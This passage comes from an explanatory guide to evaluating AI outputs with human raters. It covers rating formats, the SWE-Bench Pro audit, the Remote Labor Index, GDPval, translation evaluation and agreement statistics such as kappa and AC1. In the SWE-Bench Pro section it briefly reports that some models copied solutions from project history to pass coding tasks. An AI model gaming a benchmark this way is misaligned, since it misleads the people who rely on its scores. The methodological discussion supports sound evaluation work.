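The evaluator also needs a rule for combining ratings. Suppose three raters give an answer 5, 5 and 2 for clarity. A majority vote gives 5 and an average gives 4. In a consensus discussion, the third rater might point out that the answer's last sentence contradicts its first, and all three might settle on 2.

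*Majority vote* suits pass-or-fail decisions. If three raters judge independently and each is right 80% of the time, the majority is right 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 89.6% of the time. The gain shrinks if the raters tend to make the same mistakes, and disappears if they always do.

Averaging keeps more information about degree, but it treats the steps from 1 to 2 and from 4 to 5 as equal, though the scale doesn't guarantee that they are. It can also be unfair if raters score different items, because a system scored by a harsh rater looks worse. *Human Evaluation of Large Language Models* recommends statistical models that estimate each rater's severity separately from the quality of the output. The many-facet Rasch model is one example.

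*Consensus* is good at catching oversights, but the most confident rater may prevail. It also replaces three independent judgements with one joint judgement, so the original ratings are worth keeping.

### Choosing a rating format

| Format | What the rater does | Data it yields | Load on the rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | Decides whether an output meets a standard | The share of outputs that pass, with no degrees of quality | Low if the standard is sharp |
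| Likert | Picks a point on an ordered scale, such as 1 to 5 | Ordered scores that can show an absolute level | Has to keep the whole scale in mind |
| Pairwise | Picks the better of two outputs, sometimes with a tie allowed | A ranking with no absolute level | Has to read two outputs, and the number of pairs grows quickly |
| Rubric | Scores several criteria separately | A profile of strengths and weaknesses | Grows with the number of criteria and how closely they are linked |

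A rubric can contain the other formats. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, distinguish analytic rubrics, which score each dimension separately, from atomic ones, which break quality down into yes-or-no statements. More criteria do not always make a rubric harder to use. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (2026) draws on research into mental load, which attributes difficulty to how many things a rater has to consider at once, how much they depend on one another and how ambiguous they are. Ten independent yes-or-no checks may therefore be easier than three ratings that depend on one another.

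Zhao and colleagues had the same specialists judge the same paintings both by rating them and by choosing between pairs. Agreement between the specialists' rankings, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.795 for pairwise choices and 0.697 for ratings. The specialists rated every painting before comparing them, so familiarity may account for some of the gain.

Pairwise comparison also took far more of the specialists' time, roughly 108 hours against 7 for ratings. A set of *n* items has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so each category of 50 paintings had 1,225, of which the specialists judged 612. Pairwise choices don't measure absolute quality, so the researchers had to use paintings with closely matching ratings to place the ranking on a 1-to-5 scale.

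Pairwise comparison does not always produce more agreement. In *AttuneBench* (2026), a benchmark of emotional intelligence, the same three raters agreed on 74.6% of binary judgements but only 57.6% of pairwise ones, not far above the 50% expected from tossing a coin. *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026) suggests a reason. After a pilot, the study switched from asking which of two replies was more reasonable to asking whether each reply was reasonable, because people seemed to treat reasonableness as a yes-or-no matter and forcing them to choose added noise. The specialists may have agreed more because their field has established standards for ranking paintings.

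Pairwise comparison isn't necessarily quicker per item, either. *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) found no significant time advantage among eight participants, although the participants said that comparing felt more natural.

Raters agree more often when using binary formats, partly because these formats ignore small differences. Two raters who choose 4 and 5 disagree on a five-point scale but agree that the answer passes. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* reports chance-corrected agreement of 0.68 after merging five levels into two, and gives both 0.45 and 0.54 for the original five. The researchers based their findings on the two-level labels and used the finer ones only for description.

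The best format depends on the decision. If the health service wants to know whether its chatbot's answers are clear enough to release, a binary question or an anchored scale will help more than a ranking. If it is choosing between two versions of the chatbot that both seem acceptable, a pairwise comparison may pick up a difference that a five-point scale would miss.

### OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro

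OpenAI estimated, partly through structured review, that about 30% of the coding tasks in SWE-Bench Pro are broken. It published the audit in 2026, after the analytics firm Artificial Analysis dropped the benchmark in mid-June. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis had found that some models copied the solution from a project's history.

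An automatic filter flagged 286 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks as possibly broken. OpenAI then reviewed those 286 in two ways. In the first, AI agents inspected each task's code, ran its tests and studied how models had failed, and a researcher made the final decision. This agent pipeline identified 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the public tasks.

In the second, experienced software engineers reviewed the same tasks, with five engineers on each. OpenAI trained them on the benchmark's goals, the categories of fault and the difficult cases. They could consult the pipeline's analysis only after forming their own judgement from the problem description, the tests and the reference solution. They then assigned a label and a severity rating, and escalated disagreements and low-confidence cases. The engineers identified 249 tasks (34.1%) as broken.

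The faults fell into four main categories. Some tests rejected correct solutions because they enforced details that weren't in the task, and some task descriptions left out requirements that the tests checked. Other descriptions were misleading. In one task described by The Decoder, the instructions specified one space but the hidden test required two. The fourth category was low-coverage tests, which checked so little that an incomplete solution could pass.

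Most of the difference between the two reviews came from this last category, low coverage. It was the fault engineers chose most often for 9.4% of the benchmark (about 69 tasks), compared with 4.1% (about 30 tasks) for the pipeline. If each task has one leading fault, this would account for 39 of the 49 extra tasks. Without the low-coverage tasks, the engineers' total would be about 25% of the benchmark and the pipeline's about 23%.

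The definition of "broken" may also explain why other audits reached different figures. The post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, on the forum LessWrong, describes a check of 100 random tasks, done with help from Anthropic's model Claude. The check often found that tests barely covered the required feature. A commenter who checked the whole benchmark estimated that 15% to 24% of tasks were unsolvable. That estimate would not include tasks with overly lenient tests, which are easy to pass, so the lower figure does not necessarily contradict the engineers'.

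The engineers' judgements are hard to assess because OpenAI published no chance-corrected agreement coefficient for them. It reports a 74% overlap between the engineers' categories and the pipeline's, but this doesn't measure whether the five engineers agreed with one another, so a reader can't tell which verdicts were unanimous and which were split. The engineers may also have moved towards the pipeline's view, since they could read its analysis before recording a label.

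The engineers reviewed only flagged tasks, so their count leaves out any broken tasks among the other 445. OpenAI also reports no baseline for how often engineers would call a sound task broken, whereas METR's study of project maintainers had such a baseline. Mixing some unflagged tasks into the engineers' work would have helped with both problems.

### The Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI agents could do freelance work, from architecture to audio editing. The benchmark has 240 projects, each with a brief, input files and finished work by a paid professional. Its main measure, the automation rate, is the share of projects on which an agent's work is at least as good as the professional's.

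The evaluators studied videos and written instructions. They learned to judge each piece of work as a reasonable client would, to excuse an agent's minor flaws if the professional's version had similar ones, and to watch for common AI failures, such as unreadable text in images. The researchers revised the instructions and checked the evaluators' work until agreement on a random subset of projects was at least 85%.

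Three evaluators judged each project. Each evaluator read the brief, examined the professional's work and compared it with the agent's. They rated the agent's work as unacceptable, as good as the professional's, or better, and justified the rating in writing. The last two ratings counted as success, and the majority decided the result. Evaluators took 11.4 minutes on average and could stop early if they found a critical flaw.

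In a second evaluation, evaluators compared two agents' work on the same project. They chose which version came closer to what a client would accept, or rated the two equally close, and made a similar choice about overall quality. The quality judgement counted only if both versions were acceptable. Each comparison took 17.4 minutes on average.

Evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time on acceptability but only 56.9% of the time on the three-way comparisons. One reason for the gap is that almost all the work failed. The best agent had an automation rate of 2.5%. If two evaluators each passed a random 2.5% of the work, they would still agree 0.975² + 0.025² = 95.1% of the time. Individual evaluators probably passed somewhat more than 2.5%, because a lone vote to pass does not change the majority's decision. At a 5% pass rate, they would agree 90.5% of the time by chance. The 94.4% agreement is therefore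 weak evidence that evaluators could tell acceptable work from unacceptable work.

With three equally likely options, by contrast, evaluators would agree by chance 33% of the time, so 56.9% is well above chance. The comparisons were also harder. A video that lasts eight seconds when the client wanted eight minutes is plainly unacceptable, and so is one with childlike drawings, but people can reasonably disagree about which is closer to acceptable. Evaluators chose opposite winners only 5.9% of the time. In the other 37.2%, one evaluator preferred a version and the other called it a tie, so most disagreements were about whether a difference was big enough to matter.

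Mazeika and colleagues also checked the verdicts without relying on agreement between evaluators. They re-examined every piece of AI work that evaluators had accepted, to remove false passes. Two of the researchers then reviewed a random sample of 50 projects and found no acceptable work that evaluators had rejected. From this sample they calculated, with 95% confidence, that evaluators wrongly rejected at most 5.8% of projects. That limit is more than twice the best agent's automation rate, so evaluators could have missed a few successes. Evaluators also knew which version the professional had made, so the evaluation was not blind.

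Agreement on acceptability will be more informative as agents improve, because evaluators will agree less often by chance. In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported that Anthropic's Fable 5 had an automation rate of 15.8%. Two evaluators who each accepted work at random at that rate would agree 73.4% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues expected agreement to fall as the work became more complex and its flaws less obvious, but the new results did not include an updated agreement figure. The benchmark's current web page, Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, still gives 94.4%.

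### What a rubric leaves out

Mazeika and colleagues first tried writing a detailed rubric for each project, but gave this up because an agent's work could satisfy the rubric and still fall below professional standards, particularly in design. Critics of structured review have the same worry about tight rubrics in general. Raters can easily agree on whether a logo has the right dimensions, but not on whether it looks good. A team that wants high agreement may keep the first criterion and drop the second, which makes its scores more reliable but less valid. *The Anatomy of a Personal Health Agent* made a similar trade-off when it cut items from its rubric.

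A list of criteria can also narrow the rater's attention. Chen and colleagues warn that telling judges what to look at permits them to ignore everything else. They also cite a proof that, for any fixed, finite list of criteria, some true standard of quality has zero correlation with the rubric's scores. This is a good reason not to use one rubric for every kind of task. It is a weaker objection to a rubric for one narrow dimension, because the proof shows only that such a standard exists, and the evaluator may not care about it. Much of the other evidence in their survey concerns model judges, and a human rater may be more willing than a model to mention a fault that is not on the list.

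Defenders of rubrics reply that unwritten standards also omit criteria, and that nobody can see which ones. With a written rubric, a critic can at least identify a missing criterion and ask for it to be added. Zhao and colleagues point out that when experts give one overall score, some put more weight on technique and others on mood, so they can appear to disagree about quality when they differ only in their priorities.

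The Remote Labor Index also shows that structured review does not require a long checklist. Its evaluators made one overall judgement, but they had the same training, imagined the same client and used a professional's work as a reference point. This protocol can account for qualities that are hard to specify, but a verdict of "unacceptable" alone reveals less about what went wrong than a checklist would, so the written justifications matter.

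Evaluators who use a detailed rubric can look for what it misses by adding a question about overall acceptability and a space for comments, then examining outputs that score well on the listed criteria but badly overall. The free-text notes that *EvoCowork* collected alongside its raters' decisions could serve this purpose. For the medical chatbot, raters might give an answer 5 for clarity but repeatedly comment that it talks down to the patient. The health service should then add tone as a separate dimension and leave the clarity anchors unchanged.

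## How does expert judgement differ from structured review?

Trained raters judge answers against a rubric, while experts draw on their professional training, their field's published guidelines and the mistakes they have seen at work. A pharmacist who reads the chatbot's answer about ibuprofen can think to ask, without a rubric, whether the patient also takes a diuretic, and may spot a danger that the rubric's writer never considered. Most of the other differences between the two protocols follow from this difference in standards.

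### Comparing the protocols

| | Structured human review | Expert judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the standard | The rubric and its anchors | The profession's knowledge and norms |
| How raters qualify | Training and practice scoring | Credentials and experience, sometimes with a test |
| Raters per item | Usually two or more | Anything from one to a panel, depending on cost |
| Form of the score | Often a score for each criterion | Often one overall verdict |
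| Written reasons | Less important, since the criteria show what failed | Important, since a bare verdict explains nothing |
| Disputes | Someone checks which rating fits the rubric | Experts vote, discuss or defer to a senior colleague |

Credentials show that a rater has done the job, but not that the rater grades consistently. A rater can pass practice scoring by applying the rubric perfectly and still miss any error the rubric leaves out. Evaluators who can afford it ask for both credentials and practice scoring.

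There is no accepted number of experts per item. OpenAI had five engineers review each task in its audit of SWE-Bench Pro, while METR had one maintainer review each code change. When only one expert reviews an item, nobody can tell how much of the judgement reflects the quality of the work and how much reflects that expert's taste.

An overall verdict lets the expert decide how much each fault matters. Suppose an answer scores 5 for clarity, tone, format and citations but 1 for clinical safety. The average is 4.2, which looks good, but a doctor would reject the answer. However, the verdict alone doesn't show how the doctor weighed each fault. Written reasons help, although a reason written after the verdict may not be what led to it.

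Disputes between experts are also harder to settle. When two trained raters disagree, an adjudicator can often show that one of them misread the rubric, but two competent experts can disagree, as clinicians often do, and have no agreed text to consult.

### Combining several experts

Suppose five doctors rate the clinical safety of the ibuprofen answer from 1 to 5. Four general practitioners give it a 4. The fifth doctor, a kidney specialist, gives it a 1 because it never mentions diuretics, which can make taking ibuprofen with blood-pressure tablets more dangerous.

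The simplest method is to average the scores, which gives 3.4. If the doctors did not confer, their ratings are independent, and the evaluator can use them to calculate inter-rater reliability. But no doctor gave a 3.4, and the average hides the specialist's warning.

A majority vote also leaves the ratings independent. If a rating of 3 or more counts as safe, the answer passes by four votes to one. Voting works best when each expert is about equally likely to be right. Here the outvoted doctor may be the only one of the five with the relevant knowledge.

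In a discussion, a specialist can explain a problem and the others can change their minds. As with any consensus score, only ratings recorded before the discussion are independent. Professional rank is a particular risk with experts, since a junior doctor who is right may still not want to contradict a consultant.

Some evaluators send conflicting ratings to a senior adjudicator. The original ratings are still independent of each other, but the final score depends on one person, whose opinion is not independent if they have seen the earlier scores. An adjudicator who sees only disputed items will also miss any error that the first raters all made.

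Having one expert revise another's work involves the same trade-off. In *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025), expert raters corrected existing annotations of translation errors instead of starting afresh. This improved the ratings, but the two sets aren't independent evidence of reliability because the second rater started from the first one's annotations.

The *Delphi method*, which researchers at RAND developed in the 1950s, lets experts exchange reasons without the social pressure of a meeting. Each expert first rates alone and writes a reason. A facilitator then sends everyone an anonymous summary, which might include the median score, the spread and the reasons. The experts rate again, and repeat this for a fixed number of rounds or until the scores stop changing. In the example, the general practitioners would read that an unnamed colleague was worried about diuretics and might lower their scores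 to 2.

Only the first round of a Delphi exercise gives independent ratings. Scores usually move closer together in later rounds, partly because of good arguments and partly because people move towards the median. High agreement in the last round therefore shows that the panel converged, but is only weak evidence that a new panel would reach the same score. Repeated rounds also take a lot of expert time, so the method is better suited to writing a rubric or settling a few hard cases than to scoring thousands of outputs.

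### GDPval

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes an OpenAI benchmark in which professionals write the tasks and grade the results. The benchmark has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in nine sectors of the US economy. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and a professional's finished work, such as a spreadsheet or a slide deck. The grading results come from the 220 tasks that OpenAI published.

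OpenAI recruited experts through LinkedIn and direct outreach. It required at least four years of full-time experience in the occupation, and the experts averaged 14 years. OpenAI checked applicants' CVs and backgrounds, interviewed them, trained them and gave them a quiz. Graders also filled in a questionnaire specific to their occupation. About one applicant in ten was accepted. Most of the experts came from the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada, and none of the paper's authors graded any work.

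For each comparison, a grader from the relevant occupation read the request and the reference files, then ranked unlabelled pieces of work by how well they fulfilled the request and had to justify the ranking in writing. OpenAI ran each model three times on every task and had three experts grade each result, which makes nine comparisons per task, or 1,980 per model.

The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the professional's work in 47.6% of comparisons. Graders' written reasons showed why models lost, which a win rate alone could not. The most common problem was failing to follow the instructions fully. Factual errors appeared in only about 2% to 3% of samples from the four models that OpenAI analysed.

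The blinding was imperfect. OpenAI removed model names from files but left the style and content alone, so graders may have recognised some models. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, for example, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

To measure agreement, Patwardhan and colleagues give each verdict a number: 1 if the grader prefers the model's work, 0 if the grader prefers the professional's, and 0.5 for a tie. The agreement between two graders with verdicts *H*₁ and *H*₂ is

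1 − |*H*₁ − *H*₂|

Two identical verdicts score 1, a preference and a tie score 0.5, and opposite preferences score 0. If three graders give verdicts of 1, 0.5 and 0, the three pairs score 0.5, 0.5 and 0, which averages 0.33. The paper averages over all pairs of graders for each piece of work, then over all of a model's work.

On this measure, human graders agreed with one another 70.8% of the time. An automated grader that OpenAI built from GPT-5 agreed with the human graders 65.7% of the time, using a rubric that experts had written and checked for each task. The figures exclude 12 of the 220 tasks, which the automated grader could not grade reliably. It also agreed less with the experts on work by OpenAI's stronger models. OpenAI still recommends human experts and does not consider the automated grader a full substitute.

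The paper does not report a standard agreement coefficient. It describes Cohen's kappa, Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha as "less directly applicable" because the verdicts are ordinal (ranked). This is a weak reason, since versions of kappa and alpha exist for ordinal scores.

The choice matters because the paper's measure, like the Remote Labor Index's agreement figures, does not correct for chance agreement. Without ties, graders who picked winners at random, but at the model's actual win rate, would agree 50% of the time on a model that won half its comparisons and 78% of the time on GPT-4o, which won only 12.5%. Patwardhan and colleagues found that agreement was highest for the weaker models. They suggest that these models' work is easier to tell apart from a professional's, which may be true, but chance alone would produce the same pattern.

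The five-point gap between human graders and the automated grader is larger than it first appears, because chance is 50%. Human graders are about 21 points above chance, and the automated grader is about 16.

OpenAI also asked other experts to review work by GPT-5 that had lost to a professional's. In 23% of these ratings, the new expert thought the model's work was better. The most common rating was "acceptable but subpar", and about 29% called the work bad or catastrophic. The rating options referred to the original grader's decision, so the new experts probably knew that the model had lost, which may have made them less willing to overturn the original verdict.

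Expert grading is expensive. An expert took 109 minutes on average to assess a piece of work, compared with 404 minutes to do the task. Each assessment cost about $86, so 1,980 comparisons for one model would cost about $170,000. The true figure is probably lower, because OpenAI timed experts only on their first attempt at each question, and experts could rank several pieces of work together.

These results describe models from 2025. An article by EconoTimes from October 2026 notes that OpenAI reported no GDPval result for GPT-6 Astra.

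### Translators and crowd workers

Machine translation researchers learned early how much the choice of raters can matter. In 2018, a team at Microsoft claimed that its system translated Chinese news into English as well as people did. The raters were bilingual crowd workers, people who do small paid tasks online. *Attaining the Unattainable?* (2018) repeated the evaluation with professional translators and with bilingual speakers who had no translation qualifications. It noted that the original study gave few details about its raters and did not report how much they agreed with each other.

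Other work had already suggested that crowd workers were too lenient. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) cites a comparison across 11 languages in which crowd workers scored machine translations higher than professionals did and corrected very little. Yet crowd workers supplied about two-thirds of the ratings in the 2019 competition at WMT, an annual conference that ranks translation systems. According to *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation* (2020), fewer than half of those crowd ratings came from workers who had passed quality control.

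The largest comparison, *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021), came from Google. It evaluated English-to-German and Chinese-to-English translations from WMT's 2020 competition. Each language pair had ten versions of the text, including three human translations into German and two into English.

Six professional translators for each language pair marked up to five errors in every segment. They labelled each error with a type, such as mistranslation or grammar, and a severity. This method is called Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM). A major error adds 5 points to the score, a minor error 1 and a minor punctuation error 0.1, while a segment too garbled to analyse scores 25, so lower scores are better. If a German version of "Do not take ibuprofen with these tablets" left out the "not" and misplaced a comma, it would score 5.1.

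Freitag and colleagues also had two other groups rate the same translations on a simple scale from 0 to 6. One group consisted of crowd workers and the other of six different professional translators. For Chinese to English, WMT's official raters were crowd workers too. Some of the resulting ranks were:

| Translation | WMT's official ranking | Crowd workers, 0–6 scale | Professionals, 0–6 scale | Professionals, marking errors |
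|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human A | Not ranked | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Human B | 9 | 7 | 2 | 2 |
| VolcTrans | 1 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| DiDi_NLP | 2 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| THUNLP | 8 | 1 | 7 | 7 |

WMT ranked Human B last of nine, while the professionals ranked it above every machine. DiDi_NLP fell from second in the WMT ranking to ninth in the professionals' ranking. Across all the systems, the WMT ranking correlated negatively with the ranking based on marked errors.

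Crowd workers and professionals both used the 0-to-6 scale, so it gives the fairest comparison of the two groups. Professionals ranked the two human translations highest, whereas crowd workers ranked a machine translation first and Human B seventh. Professionals' average scores for the German translations also varied more, from 3.32 to 5.16, compared with 4.85 to 5.31 for crowd workers. Three professionals rated each segment, but only one crowd worker did, so some of the crowd's odd rankings may be noise that more ratings would have removed.

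WMT's official ranking differed in other ways. Its Chinese-to-English raters compared each translation with a human reference without consulting the Chinese original. Its English-to-German raters were researchers and translators, yet their ranking also correlated weakly with the errors the professionals marked, so the use of crowd workers can't fully explain the disagreement.

Hiring professionals changed the ranking more than marking errors did. The two groups of professionals ranked the systems similarly, although one marked errors and the other only gave scores. They agreed much less on individual segments, with a correlation of about 0.5, so the method matters more when an evaluator wants to know what is wrong with a particular translation.

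In the Chinese-to-English evaluation, the harshest professional translator gave an average of 6.27 error points per segment, and the most lenient gave 3.50. This difference did little harm to the ranking because each translator rated all ten versions of the same documents, so a harsh rater penalised every system.

Freitag and colleagues measure everyone else against the professionals' error marks. A low correlation therefore shows that crowd workers disagreed with professionals, but does not by itself show who was right. The best evidence for the professionals is that they ranked every human translation above every machine translation. That order was probably correct in 2020, but this argument depends on assuming so.

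### What translation evaluation adopted

WMT moved towards error marking, but in a simpler form than MQM. *Error Span Annotation* (2024) proposed that raters mark where each error is and how severe it is, then give the translation an overall score. Raters do not name the type of error, so they do not have to learn MQM's categories. In the paper's tests, this took 32% less time than MQM and produced higher agreement.

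*Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 2025 competition used Error Span Annotation for most language pairs and full MQM for only two, English to Korean and Japanese to Chinese. For its 2026 competition, WMT (2026) planned an evaluation based on Error Span Annotation that would contrast the systems' translations.

Only some of the raters in 2025 were professional translators. Translators worked on Estonian and Icelandic, for example, but the Czech raters included students and researchers, and several other languages used what the organisers call a "paid expert crowd" of bilingual native speakers. Correlations between raters ranged from 0.17 for Maasai to 0.96 for Egyptian Arabic. Because "expert" can describe such different people, readers need to know who the raters were.

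WMT also had good reason to keep using human raters. One system, Shy-hunyuan-MT, came first in the automatic ranking for all but one language pair, though human raters placed it considerably lower. Its developers had used similar automatic metrics to train it, which may explain the difference.

Freitag and colleagues found a large gap between human and machine translations, but they tested an earlier generation of systems. In 2025, human translations reached the top group in only 6 of the 15 language pairs that included them. Gemini 2.5 Pro matched or outperformed the human translation in 10 pairs.

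### Are experts always the better raters?

Experts often find errors that other people miss, but this may be partly because they take more time. In *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2026) had two groups re-evaluate eight English-to-Russian translations from WMT's 2024 competition. One group was made up of 13 professional translators, who used a new protocol with five levels of severity. The other was made up of native Russian speakers with advanced English, who did not need a degree or experience in translation. They used nearly the same protocol as WMT's original raters.

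| | Median time per segment | Errors found per segment |
|---|---|---|
| WMT's original raters | 34 seconds | 0.65 |
| Native speakers with advanced English | 2.5 minutes | 3.34 |
| Professional translators | 6.3 minutes | 4.66 |

The native speakers found five times as many errors as WMT's raters. They had to meet stricter entry requirements, but they also spent four times as long on each segment and had extra examples of Russian errors in their guidelines. The study can't show how much each of these factors contributed. Professional translators found even more errors, but they took longer and used a different protocol. An evaluator with a fixed budget might therefore do better to give careful non-experts enough time than to hire experts and rush them.

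The rankings also changed. On overall scores, WMT's ratings of these segments separated the eight translations into only two groups, while the native speakers' ratings separated them into six and the professionals' into seven. Most of the researchers work at Yandex, whose system produced one of the eight translations, but that system ranked fifth on overall scores with both WMT's raters and the professionals.

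A reviewer who finds more errors does not necessarily find the right ones. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) compared separate rounds of human error marking on data from WMT's 2023 competition. The overlap between marked passages had an F1 score of at most 0.51, where 1 would mean identical marks. When one rater marks an error, another therefore often leaves it alone or marks it differently.

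Expertise is also specific to a subject. Kocmi and colleagues chose texts that raters could judge without specialist knowledge of the topic. A professional translator might review a news article very well but miss a wrong dose in a medicine leaflet. The evaluator would need a pharmacist who reads both languages for the leaflet, or a translator and a pharmacist who each check what they know.

Experts are the wrong raters for some dimensions. If the health service wants to know whether patients are satisfied with its chatbot, it has to ask patients, because a doctor can only guess. Similarly, ordinary readers can better judge than experts whether they enjoyed a story. Kocmi and colleagues found that literary texts got the highest scores of any text type in 2025, and warn that raters who look for errors may reward a translation that is technically correct but loses the author's voice or the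 reader's enjoyment.

An employer may apply yet another standard. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own work and that none met the standard it expects of an employee. GDPval's graders chose the better of two pieces of work, which doesn't show whether an employer would accept either one.

Experts in the same field can share blind spots because they have read the same textbooks and learned the same conventions. They may all overlook the same problem or penalise an unfamiliar approach that works. Kocmi and colleagues suggest that some human translations might have ranked low because of raters' preferences in style and wording. If raters share such a preference, high agreement between them would not reveal it.

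GDPval by design uses graders from the same occupation as the person who did the original work, so they can share that occupation's biases. An accountant may admire a spreadsheet that follows every convention of the trade but leaves the client confused. Adding more accountants would make the average score more stable but wouldn't correct the bias. An evaluator who suspects such a bias can ask a few clients to rate the same work separately and compare their scores with the accountants' before combining the two.

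## How is agreement between raters calculated?

The simplest measure of inter-rater reliability is percent agreement, the share of items to which two raters give the same score. The Remote Labor Index's 94.4% is a percent agreement, and raters could have come close to it by chance. Most agreement coefficients therefore correct for chance agreement.

### Cohen's kappa

Suppose raters A and B label two sets of 100 chatbot answers as safe or unsafe. The first set is an even mix, and the second is mostly safe.

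| | Mixed set | Mostly safe set |
|---|---|---|
| Both say safe | 46 | 90 |
| Both say unsafe | 46 | 2 |
| Only A says safe | 4 | 4 |
| Only B says safe | 4 | 4 |
| Percent agreement | 92% | 92% |

Jacob Cohen's kappa, published in 1960, compares the observed agreement with the agreement expected if each rater assigned labels at random but kept the same share of "safe" labels. In the mixed set, each rater calls half the answers safe. With random labelling, both would say "safe" on 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of answers and "unsafe" on another 25%, so chance agreement is 0.50. In the mostly safe set, each rater calls 94 answers safe and 6 unsafe, so chance agreement is 0.94² + 0.06² = 0.8872.

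Write *P*ₒ for observed agreement and *P*ₑ for chance agreement. The raters beat chance by *P*ₒ − *P*ₑ, and the most they could have beaten it by is 1 − *P*ₑ. Kappa is the first as a share of the second:

κ = (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ) ÷ (1 − *P*ₑ)

Perfect agreement gives 1, chance-level agreement gives 0, and anything worse than chance is negative. For the two sets:

- Mixed: (0.92 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50) = 0.84
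- Mostly safe: (0.92 − 0.8872) ÷ (1 − 0.8872) = 0.0328 ÷ 0.1128 = 0.29

*Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) points out that chance agreement comes from a model of how raters would label items if they had no real basis for agreeing, not from direct observation. Different coefficients use different models, so they can give very different results for the same ratings.

### When almost every answer gets the same label

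Kappa depends on *prevalence*, the share of items in each category, so it can be low even when percent agreement is high. Statisticians often call this a paradox. In the mostly safe set, the low kappa reflects real disagreement about which answers are unsafe. The raters agreed on only 2 of the 10 answers that at least one of them called unsafe.

Calculating agreement separately for each label shows this. The formula is twice the number of items on which both raters used the label, divided by the total number of times the two raters used it. For "safe" that is 180 ÷ 188 = 96%, and for "unsafe" it is 4 ÷ 12 = 33%. In the mixed set, both figures are 92%. *Statistical Methods For Inter-Rater Reliability Assessment* (2002) credits Cicchetti and Feinstein (1990) with pointing out that researchers may want to know about positive and negative responses separately. A health service that wants to catch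 dangerous answers would want to know that agreement on "unsafe" was only 33%.

Kappa is less informative when a sample contains almost no variety. If only one rater calls every answer safe, chance agreement and observed agreement both equal the other rater's share of "safe" labels, so kappa is exactly 0. *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.00 for two raters who gave the same score to 13 of 14 models. It also reports 0.00 for an attribute on which the raters agreed about all 14. The formula can't produce that second result. If every score was identical, it gives 0 ÷ 0, which is undefined, so the reported zero is probably a software convention. In a sample with so little variety, a kappa of 0 leaves open whether the raters can tell the categories apart.

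Lopsided samples are common in safety evaluation, where nearly every answer may get the same label. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) therefore reports both percent agreement and chance-corrected coefficients.

### Gwet's alternative

The statistician Kilem Gwet proposed a different correction for chance agreement, called AC1. *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement* (Gwet, 2008) presents it as a more stable coefficient that avoids kappa's paradoxes. Gwet reasons that raters guess only on hard cases, whereas kappa's chance calculation treats every rating as a possible guess. The book chapter *Constructing Agreement Coefficients* explains this reasoning at more length.

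Since nobody can see which ratings were guesses, AC1 estimates their share from how evenly the raters spread their labels. With two categories, and an average share π of "safe" labels, the estimate is 4π(1 − π). Two guessers pick the same one of two labels half the time, so chance agreement is 2π(1 − π). The rest of the formula is the same as kappa's. In the mostly safe set:

- Chance agreement: 2 × 0.94 × 0.06 = 0.1128
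- AC1: (0.92 − 0.1128) ÷ (1 − 0.1128) = 0.91

In the mixed set, AC1 and kappa are both 0.84. So when agreement stays at 92%, AC1 rises and kappa falls as the labels become more lopsided.

Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, object that 2π(1 − π) is really the probability that two independent raters *disagree*. As a result, AC1 can be high for raters who show no skill. If A and B each called a random 94% of answers safe without reading them, they would agree 88.7% of the time. Kappa would be 0, but AC1 would be 0.87. In Vach and Gerke's example, two raters each give 90% positive ratings and disagree as much as those totals allow. AC1 is still 0.76, while kappa is −0.11.

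The estimate of how much the raters guessed is also doubtful for balanced samples. In the mixed set it is 100%, although the raters agreed on 92 of the 100 answers.

*Multi-Label Agreement* cites simulations by Konstantinidis, Le and Gao in which AC1 often varied less from sample to sample than several versions of kappa. That is a practical advantage with a small, lopsided sample, but it doesn't resolve Vach and Gerke's objection about what AC1 measures.

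Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017), in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, recommend AC1 based on a real example in which they found kappa misleading. Three evaluators classified 57 clinical trials by whether the researchers had randomised individuals or whole communities. Observed agreement was 84%, but kappa was 0.04 and AC1 was 0.88.

One evaluator never chose "community", and the other two chose it four and six times. All three agreed on 48 trials (84%), none of which can have been labelled "community" because one evaluator never used that label. The ten "community" labels must therefore fall on the other nine trials, so two evaluators can have chosen "community" for the same trial only once. The evaluators almost never picked out the same unusual trials, which is reflected in the kappa of 0.04 but not in the AC1 of 0.88.

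This example also shows why a paper should define percent agreement when there are more than two raters. The published 84% is the share of trials on which all three raters agreed. The average pair agreed on 89%, which explains how AC1 could be higher than 84%.

Percent agreement is enough if readers only need to know how often a second rater would give the same label. If raters are supposed to detect something rare, kappa and the agreement on the rare label are more useful. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) reports percent agreement, kappa and AC1 together, which at least lets readers see that the figures conflict. An evaluator can also add more suspected unsafe answers to the sample that both raters score, but kappa then describes the enriched sample, not everyday traffic.

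### Ordered scales, more raters and missing ratings

Kappa has an equivalent form that makes it easier to extend:

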